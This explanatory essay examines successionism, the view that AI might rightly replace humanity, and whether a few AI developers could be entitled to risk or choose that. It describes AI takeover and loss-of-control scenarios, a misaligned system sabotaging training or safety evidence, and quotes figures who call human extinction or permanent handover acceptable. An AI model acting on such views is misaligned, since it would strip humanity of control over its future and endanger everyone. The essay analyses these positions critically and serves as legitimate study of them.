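# AI developers unilaterally choosing to let AI systems replace humanity

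## What it would mean for a few developers to let AI replace humanity

Replacement, or succession, is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take humanity's place, either because humans die out or because they permanently lose control of their future. It has become a practical question because several companies now say they want to build AI more capable than any person, and some of their developers expect that AI to replace humanity. A few of those developers would welcome this. The view that replacement would be good, or at least acceptable, is called successionism.

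The moral problem is largely that a handful of people might decide to build or release such a system, while the consequences would fall on more than eight billion. Could so small a group ever be entitled to let AI replace humanity, or to seriously risk it, without everyone else's permission?

### The forms replacement could take

In the most direct form of replacement, an AI system whose goals conflict with human survival, or a person directing one, kills everyone within a short time, for instance by releasing engineered diseases.

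Humans could also die out without a massacre. Suppose AI systems come to do nearly all the work, and land, energy and money go to keeping the machines running. People lose the means to support themselves, or have fewer children, and over some generations the population falls to zero. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarize an account by Kulveit and others of how such a decline might begin. In their account, the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences as incentives change, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, also counts a future in which people merge with machines as extinction, because it considers digital "humans" fundamentally different from us. Those who hope to live on in that way would presumably disagree.

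Humans might instead survive, perhaps in comfort, but with no lasting say over the direction of the world. They would have lost control, which Chin and colleagues define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A machine might feed and house people and give them much of what they want, but if they cannot redirect it, they no longer set goals for their society. AI companies tend to use a narrower definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the wider definition, people could lose control of their future even while every model still had a working off switch, if they depended on the models too heavily to use it.

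Such a loss could happen by force, by drift or on purpose. A deliberate loss is a handover, in which humans survive but give AI lasting control over the direction of the world. After moving to San Francisco, Teslo (2026) found that many people there regard this as one of the better outcomes available, and asked in *Handing over humanity* what part the consent of most of humanity would play. A handover must be permanent. A pilot who switches on the autopilot has not handed over control in this sense, because the pilot can switch it off again.

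### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It matters to replacement because a system that could plan better than any person might also defeat attempts to restrain it. Many developers expect to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Teslo reports talk that this is only months away, but adds that people close to a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society.

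Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, perhaps because its training rewarded behavior that only resembled what the makers wanted. If such a system were superintelligent, it might kill people or displace them without anyone having chosen that result.

Successful alignment would remove that danger, but an aligned system would still do what particular people intend, so it matters a good deal which people. Alignment also doesn't guarantee control. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* requires that powerful systems be both "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls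 for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

### Who decides what to train, use and release

Few organizations can afford to train the strongest models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the leaders, and their rivals Microsoft and Meta have similar ambitions. Microsoft has set up a superintelligence team and Meta has renamed its AI research arm to stress the same goal, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

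Executives at such a company first decide whether to train a new model, then whether staff may use it internally, and finally whether to release it to customers. Internal use attracts the least notice and may matter most, because a model used inside the company can help build its successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using its models in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also places the near-term danger of sabotage mainly in internal use, because a misaligned system widely used at an AI developer might tamper with the training of later systems or with the evidence about their safety.

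That policy, in force since July 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report under it every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Staff draft the report. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any resulting development or deployment. They share their decision afterwards with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers create anyway. Outside reviewers examine some reports and may publish their criticism, but they have no veto.

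Two features of this arrangement are relevant to permission. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model already in internal use carries significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so outsiders may learn of the danger only after the company has started using the model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the company can also declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still go ahead.

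Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Under the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, the company may continue developing a model, use it internally and release it if the risk left over after safeguards falls within "acceptable levels", and it records its reasons. OpenAI judges what is acceptable, with advice from its own safety group and, where available, from outside experts.

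OpenAI followed this procedure with its model Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this assessment itself, using a scale it had written. The rules for the training stage are less settled. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but called full safety cases an aspiration.

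AI developers sometimes pause their own work. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August 2026 and began to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows that other developers' policies also contain conditions for halting development. But a company that writes its own conditions can revise them. Anthropic had pledged to pause if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it did so partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

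Control over the companies themselves is similarly concentrated. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Anthropic's board had seven seats in October 2026, one of them vacant; the trust fills four, shareholders fill the other three, and the chief executive breaks ties. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that month to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the proposed structure gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, while the trust elects most directors. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Truthdig lists eight members on OpenAI's board.

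Governments can intervene and employees can object, but ordinarily a few executives and directors decide. Anthropic itself writes in its policy that third parties should ideally determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### One board, three versions of a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a superintelligent system. Only the five members of its board can order the system's release, and they know that nobody will be able to recall it afterwards. They vote to release it without asking anyone outside the company.

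In version A, the five release the system so that it will replace humanity. They think AI would lead better lives than people do, and they intend humans to die out and leave the world to it. They don't much care whether that happens suddenly or over several generations. If humans survived and stayed in charge, the board would consider the release a failure.

In version B, the five want humanity to flourish. They expect the system to cure diseases and create great wealth, and they hope it will replace no one. But they think there is a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction, and they release it anyway. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles also put the probability of extinction at 10% or higher. Truthdig attributes an estimate of 25% to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of 20% to Elon Musk. Nobody has a series of past cases to check such estimates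 against, but the example requires only that the board believe its own estimate.

In version C, the board hands over power on everybody's behalf. The system is aligned, and the five have good reason to trust it. Before the release, they tell it to govern humans permanently and wisely, and it obeys. Nobody dies, and daily life may well improve, but people can't take power back through a later election or revolt, and the five can't take it back if they change their minds.

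A and B can end in the same extinction after the same vote, but they differ in what the board is trying to achieve and how likely it thinks extinction is. In C, nobody dies and, as long as alignment holds, there is no accident. The procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI deal with decisions roughly like B, in which a company weighs a danger it wants to avoid against benefits it hopes for. Whether the real danger is anywhere near 10% is a separate question.

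### A good outcome and the right to choose it

Knowing whether the release would make the world better does not settle whether the five board members may vote to make that choice for everyone else. In all three versions, they lack authorization, meaning permission from people or bodies entitled to give it.

In ordinary life, whether a decision turns out well is separate from whether the people who made it had the right to make it. A stranger who secretly takes someone's savings, invests them and returns double had no right to touch the money, even though the owner ends up richer. Voters who elect an incompetent government have chosen badly, but they had the right to choose.

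Moral theories disagree about how much the lack of permission matters in itself. A strict consequentialist, who holds that only results make acts right or wrong, would say that asking permission matters only when it improves results, for instance by exposing mistakes or preventing conflict. Rival views hold that people have claims over their own lives and government that a good result does not cancel. Most people who hold such views still allow exceptions for emergencies, such as breaking down a door to drag a sleeping neighbor out of a fire. They would ask whether the board faces a comparable emergency.

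People can therefore object to the same vote on different grounds. One critic of version A might think that AI lives would be worth less than human ones. Another might accept that they would be worth more but deny that five people may end the human species for their sake. In version B, people who accept the board's estimate of 10% can still disagree about whether the board had the right to take that risk. Someone might expect the system in version C to govern better than any parliament, yet question whether anyone had the authority to appoint it. Conversely, if nearly every adult on Earth had voted for version C in a fair referendum, the board would have a much stronger claim to authority, but the result could still be miserable.

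Industry leaders have themselves raised the question of whether developers have the authority to decide for everyone else. In a 2016 interview that Truthdig quotes, Altman said that if he weren't involved, he would ask why "these fuckers get to decide what happens to me". He also described a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but Truthdig objects that OpenAI never created one. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's leaders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on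 how much smarter than people AI can get*, they left it to society to decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. They named neither a first limit nor anyone to enforce it.

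## What AI researchers and executives have said about succession

Very few people who build AI have said publicly that they want it to replace humanity. Many more have made remarks that critics interpret that way. Some of these remarks only predict an outcome the speaker fears, and others are known only from someone else's account.

AI researchers and executives who discuss succession may predict that AI will replace humanity, accept it as tolerable, prefer it to a future that humans direct, or plan to bring it about. An engineer who predicts that machines will take over may not want them to. Speakers also differ in whether they mean extinction, a loss of control or a merger with machines.

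A post on the speaker's own account is better evidence than a rival's memory of what the speaker said at a party. People also change their minds or add qualifications, so a remark from 2014 may be a poor guide to what the speaker thinks in 2026.

### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

In 2015 Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, argued with Elon Musk about where AI was heading. Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favors humans over digital life-forms. The well-known accounts of the remark all come from people other than Page, though critics often cite it as proof that a technology executive sided with the machines.

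Musk gave the harshest version in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). If Page said that and meant it, he accepted human extinction. But Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. He was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, and he told the jury that the organization existed because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He and Page had also fallen out. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.

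Two other accounts are milder. In the New York Times's account, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. In that version Musk, rather than Page, said the machines would destroy humanity, and an exasperated Page insisted on pursuing his utopia. The passage appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark published this recollection in 2017, years before Musk's lawsuit, and Landymore repeats it in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

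The accounts agree that Page looked forward to a future full of digital minds and that Musk's fears annoyed him. This is enough to say that Page favored succession, at least through humans merging with machines. The claim that he would have accepted everyone's death rests on Musk's testimony alone. Page also stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, so even an accurate record of the argument would be weak evidence of what Google intends now.

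### Richard Sutton's welcome for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, pioneered reinforcement learning and received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, in March 2025. He has spoken about succession on the record many times, but it is less clear how far his approval of it extends.

In his bluntest remark, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes without a date, he asked listeners to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. He then asked whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life, and called it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. The quotation has an ellipsis between the killing and the question, so it may omit something that softens the remark. In the version quoted, he was asking people to consider that extinction, even by violence, might be acceptable.

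Sutton has also taken more moderate positions. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a University of Toronto event in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. AI autonomy is compatible with humans surviving and even keeping a good deal of power. Sutton's abstract for his talk *The future of AI* calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says it should be embraced with courage and pride. The abstract also opposes centralized control based on fear. Neither the abstract nor Rifat's account of the event says that Sutton wants people to die.

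Sutton gave his fullest statement in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, partly because no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole. The phrase covers both replacement by machines and the transformation of people, which many listeners would judge very differently. He encouraged people to feel good about succession. He thought they could largely choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, or to regard them as alien and be horrified. He conceded that some possible outcomes are bad.

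Near the end of that conversation, Sutton told Patel that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". He called the point very important, though his critics seldom quote it. On a generous reading, Sutton is making succession conditional on consent. But he didn't say whose consent would count, or what should happen if most people refused. Minutes earlier he had observed that most of humanity already has little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, and had warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". Perhaps he meant that individuals should choose whether to augment themselves while the larger trend continues regardless. That would protect people from forced surgery but give nobody a vote on whether to build the successors.

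Also in 2025, David Price of the Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). He added that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" (quoted in Landymore). Sutton predicts and welcomes succession, and he accepts extinction if humans turn out to be an obstacle to something better, but he has not announced a plan to cause it.

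Landymore wrote that Sutton was neither in charge of a large technology firm nor designing its models, but Sutton has since co-founded an AI company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

### Elon Musk's bootloader

On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was unfortunately more and more probable. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. On April 2, 2025, Musk repeated the prediction without saying he hoped it was wrong. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes both posts in full.

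In court in April 2026, Musk still spoke about AI much as he had in 2014. Roytburg reported that he warned AI "could kill us all", said he wanted a *Star Trek* future rather than a *Terminator* one, and described the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as safety through "AI-human symbiosis". But on October 5, 2026, he posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

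The critic Gary Marcus took Musk's post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that humanity is building its own successor species. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects these reactions. The post can also be read more narrowly, as consolation that if humanity must be a bootloader, launching something that reaches the stars is at least a good result for one. But Musk had written in 2025 that humanity appears to be a bootloader, and the two posts together come close to calling the spread of superintelligence a success for the human race. Musk doesn't mention in either post whether any humans would go along. A bootloader stops running but isn't necessarily deleted, as Arena Magazine's essay points out.

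Two weeks later Musk explained himself at more length to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on a podcast released on October 20. This account relies on selections published in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), so the gist is more reliable than the phrasing. Musk held that humans cannot expect to keep final control over machines vastly more intelligent than they are. He thought such machines would treat people somewhat as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. He still considered AI a threat to human survival. He argued that no individual could stop the technology, so he had decided to take part and try to steer it, chiefly by giving AI a curiosity that would make it find human civilization worth keeping.

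Musk thus first predicted a loss of human control with regret, and later with apparent acceptance. Teslo concludes that Musk seems to have made peace with the disappearance of humans. The October interview doesn't support this, because in it he still hopes that humans survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also noted that he continued to warn of AI's risks while recasting his old metaphor. Still, his acceptance matters more than Sutton's or Page's, because he founded xAI and can influence what a leading developer trains next.

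### Campaigners for a successor

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. The movement wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel quotes Verdon as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter to the movement whether intelligence runs on cells or chips. Samuel interprets e/acc as favoring speed even at humanity's expense, which goes further than the quoted sentence. Verdon's words express acceptance of replacement, and perhaps indifference to it, but don't call for it.

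Samuel also lists prominent people who have associated themselves with e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his profile and invested in Verdon's computer-hardware company. Sam Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of this is evidence that they want humanity to go extinct. Altman was boasting about speed, and people can support fast technological progress without sharing Verdon's view of biology.

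Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes much further than Verdon. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series it belongs to as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, where he said that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and may not be the best carrier for it. He openly prefers replacement and treats extinction as a permissible result. Faggella is trying to persuade the people who build AI, but he doesn't train frontier models himself.

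Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, according to Vox, as did staff of think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel it would be fine if humans didn't survive at all, since AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This is the clearest report of someone inside a leading company accepting human extinction. Samuel, a journalist, heard the remark directly, but she had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so others can't ask the researcher what he meant or what he works on. A biologist at the same table preferred that humans merge with AI, and expected only a select group of people to make it through.

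Attendance didn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was a guest on the podcast, and Faggella titled that conversation "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them".

*The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, explores what it would mean if Musk's metaphor were true. Davis is an essayist who doesn't speak for any AI developer and has no system to release. She argues that even a perfect plan probably couldn't ensure that superintelligence goes well for humans, and that any who remained would rightly feel marginalized. She nonetheless feels something like awe at the prospect, and compares humanity to Ellis Island immigrants whose sacrifices served other people. Teslo quotes her proposal that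 "man evolved to mine the silicon" and considers the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome human extinction. Davis predicts replacement and gives it a meaning that makes it easier to accept.

### Handover proposals in which humans survive

Nobody among these speakers has published a plan for extinction. The detailed plans concern handover, much as in version C of the boardroom example.

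Scott Alexander, an influential blogger in AI circles, describes several forms of handover in "Against Against Handover". Teslo, writing in November 2026, understands him to favor the one he titles "God". If people build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests telling it to "arrange the world as you see fit". His preference depends on a very demanding test of alignment, but that test is about safety. Whoever "our" refers to must be satisfied that the AI is good, and the passage does not separately require the consent of the people it will govern.

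Alexander also helped to lay out "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026), he wrote that Plan A would give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment. He contrasted this with a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, which he thought would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres, a hostile critic, summarizes the plan as people willingly handing all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences, which then build a utopia for them.

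"Willingly" could describe a vote of the world's adults, a treaty among governments, or a decision by whoever controls the AI at the time. Teslo, who raised the question of majority consent, also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean inside such a regime. Torres objects that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people would refuse, but rounds this up to everyone, which can't be right, since handover plainly has supporters. Torres also addresses a reply that supporters might make, that people would come around once they understood what was on offer, and considers it highly dubious. Torres describes how the transition could lead to conflict, while rejecting any response beyond debate and persuasion. Even if the prediction that people would come around were correct, it would only be a reason to ask them later, after they had heard the case, and they would not have agreed in the meantime.

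Some people who expect a handover to AI do not want it. An employee of a large AI company, who was helping to build the technology he expected to cause a handover, told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He said that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that he feared extinction more.

### Whether "successionism" hides a wider movement

Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the word "successionism" is so narrow that most of the relevant people escape criticism. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) uses a broader term, "pro-extinctionism". In Torres's account, successionists are only the faction that wants newly made, independent AIs to displace humans. A larger faction wants posthumans who are transformed versions of existing people, with enhanced bodies or minds running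 as software. Torres calls its members TESCREALists, after an acronym for a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. The two factions disagree about who should inherit the future, but Torres argues that the biological species disappears in both cases.

Altman has argued that people will survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that proposed to preserve his brain for later digitization. Dario Amodei has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also sees risks in this. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out, and that a person can consistently want posthumans to exist alongside humans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it hopeless in practice, arguing that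 once posthumans ran the world, they would have no reason to keep ordinary people, who would be useless to them and would use up resources.

Torres's last step is a forecast, which makes it a doubtful basis for labeling people. Someone who hopes to upload her own mind and wants her neighbors to live as they please does not favor their extinction, even if she is naive, or perhaps reckless, about what would follow. The forecast may also be wrong, because societies do support people who produce nothing, and laws or well-designed AI might protect those who stay as they are. The label also fits some people badly. Torres counts Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists, partly because he once wondered aloud whether humans are too sad to keep around. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They do want humanity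 to build superintelligence someday, but only after learning how to do it safely, and they favor a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside other minds.

Torres is right, though, that the narrower word can mislead. A farmer who wants to remain biological would lose as much to a ruling class of uploaded billionaires as to an AI with no human ancestry. The biologist in New York who expected only a chosen few to transition was describing the replacement of everybody else. So it makes sense to keep "successionism" for the view that AI should take humanity's place, and to ask whether each merger proposal would let people who decline go on living and still have a say.

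### How common these views are

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome replacement. Asking them how likely extinction is doesn't answer that question, because a person can expect extinction without welcoming it.

Observers have conflicting impressions of how common successionism is. Samuel wrote in Vox that it is "not a fringe view" and is gaining influence. Landymore reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, an early developer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that believers are few but hold positions of great influence. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that human disappearance would be acceptable if something better followed, but she doesn't think the position is common and finds that most people there want humanity to survive. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote an account of a June 2026 interview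 with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the subcultures of San Francisco's AI industry. It lists belief in a worthy successor as one of several motives, along with sincere optimism about humanity, a conviction that the technology is unstoppable, and fear of ending up in a permanent underclass.

Lanier and Samuel may both be right, since a rare view can still have powerful supporters. Faggella told Carson that the symposium was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson, which suggests that Faggella considers his position unusual. Reporters also tend to write about startling people. But participants in New York insisted on anonymity because they knew the view was taboo, so some supporters presumably keep quiet.

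Handover seems to have more support than extinction. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports that Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community favors handover, and thought the share was higher inside AI companies. Williams also considers the view mainstream among effective altruists, a philanthropic movement with many members in AI safety, but extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo's figure is an informed guess from someone who had recently moved to the city, and it describes a loosely defined community, not all AI researchers. A useful survey would have separate questions about extinction, handover and merger, and would distinguish people who expect an outcome from people who want it. It could also include a question about whether respondents would go ahead without public approval, which these estimates don't cover.

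### From personal remarks to company policy

The leading companies' official policies conflict with successionism. According to Vox, successionists think it is wrong to align AI with human values, which most AI companies say they are trying to do. OpenAI's leaders said in November 2026 that people must remain in control of the future. Around the same time, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports handover.

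Williams doesn't believe him. He considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays, and says that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed it much more explicitly. Such inferences deserve some caution, because an executive may speculate about a distant future without directing the company toward it, and a colleague's opinion doesn't become policy until someone with authority acts on it. Similarly, the remark by the researcher on the hotel balcony in New York shows that a major company employs at least one person who is comfortable with extinction, but not whether his managers know or agree, or whether the belief affects his work. Showing that a company intended replacement would require evidence of its decisions, such as the goals it trains into its models, the conditions it sets for release, or the minutes of its board.

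Private beliefs matter more at an AI developer than at most companies because so few people make the final decisions. A chief executive who has concluded, as Musk has, that humans will lose control whatever anyone does may see less point in delaying a release to prevent it. Musk's public remarks don't establish that he has acted on such reasoning, but the company's customers and the public would have no say if he did.

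AI companies can sincerely reject handover without saying what they expect to happen instead. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted. He thinks they have no better idea, and that they talk vaguely about doing something democratic in the hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work out the rest. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligent AI. The companies have not chosen that alternative, so they may be moving toward an outcome their leaders say they reject.

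## Intending replacement and knowingly risking it

A company can bring about humanity's replacement whether its leaders want it or dread it. Most people would judge leaders who want it more harshly. It is less clear whether the leaders' intent affects what the company is permitted to do, or only how others should judge them.

### From aiming at replacement to allowing it

People aim at replacement when their plan depends on it, either as the goal or as a step toward the goal. The board in version A has extinction as its goal. A board that wanted humans gone only to free up land and energy for data centers would also be aiming at extinction, but as a means.

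Someone can also be certain that replacement will follow without intending it. Imagine a board that releases a system to answer a great scientific question, knowing that waste heat from its computers will make the planet uninhabitable. If people survived the heat, the board would be relieved and its plan would still have worked, whereas in version A their survival would mean that the plan had failed.

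The board in version B knows there is a 10% chance of extinction, hopes it won't happen, and goes ahead. The board is reckless if the risk is serious and unjustified. Criminal law grades mental states in a similar way, though with its own definitions.

A board that never asked whether its system was dangerous would not be reckless in this sense, but it could still be at fault. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that a man who accidentally kills someone while doing lawful work is innocent if he took due care. If he did not, he "does not escape being guilty of murder". An AI company that skipped safety tests because it might not like the results would have an even weaker excuse, since it must already have suspected a danger.

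Finally, a person may allow others to bring about replacement, as a government would if it could stop a release and chose not to. Allowing can go with any of the attitudes above, since it is not itself a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of someone who deliberately lets a child drown to inherit his fortune.

Where version C falls on this scale depends on the form of replacement. Its board intends humans to permanently lose control of their future, so for that form it belongs beside version A, even if the five think of the handover as a gift. But the board does not aim at anyone's death and has good reason to expect none.

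### Applying double effect to a 10% risk

The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think that only the attack on the military target could be permissible.

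Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation has four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one. And the reason for allowing the harm must be proportionately serious. A company in version B's position can satisfy most of these conditions quite easily.

Releasing a computer program is not wrong in itself. A critic could describe the same act as exposing everyone alive to a lethal hazard without their permission, and hold that this is wrong whatever the benefits. That objection rests on the lack of permission, and the critic doesn't need the rest of the doctrine to make it.

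The company also intends only the good effect. It wants cures and wealth, and extinction would horrify it. But a person can intend to impose a risk of death without intending death. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation deliberately imposes such a risk to lower the greater risk that the patient faces without it. A company might claim to be doing the same for humanity, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something that a superintelligence might cure. But a surgeon normally has the patient's agreement and operates on someone whose odds the operation improves, whereas a healthy twenty-year-old might reasonably prefer that the company wait.

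Extinction also would not be the means to the benefits, since nobody's death helps to cure a disease. Version C does worse on this point because the board's plan for good government works by permanently taking decisions out of human hands. If permanent loss of control is a harm, the board is using a harm to produce a benefit.

None of the three conditions that the company in version B has met so far depends on the size of the risk. A 10% chance of killing more than eight billion people amounts to over 800 million deaths on average, not counting anyone born later. The company could have the same hopes and regrets if the chance were one in a billion or 90%, and only the proportionality condition distinguishes these cases. A doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain, but that doesn't justify the dose. Good intentions also don't settle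 what probability of extinction, if any, could be acceptable.

On plausible versions of the doctrine, proportionality also requires people to look for less harmful alternatives, as well as to compare total harms and benefits. Michael Walzer has argued that they must accept some burden themselves to reduce the harm. Suppose two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. The company could not defend an immediate release by pointing to everything AI might do for humanity, because most of that would still be available after the delay. It would need a reason for not waiting. Saving people who would otherwise die of curable diseases in the meantime is a serious reason, but beating a competitor to market is not.

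In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) applies the doctrine to human extinction and reaches a similar view. He argues that people need to worry about extinction even if they don't intend it. A driver who speeds through a crosswalk and endangers pedestrians is not excused by his good aim of being on time for a faculty meeting. Riedener also disagrees with Aquinas, who thought that consequences which follow an act only seldom and by accident do not make it worse. Riedener argues that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it would kill passersby only 5% of the time. He confines his argument to extinctions in which no other intelligence takes over, and leaves open whether replacement by a more perfect form of reason would be a loss, but the point about the driver applies to any grave harm.

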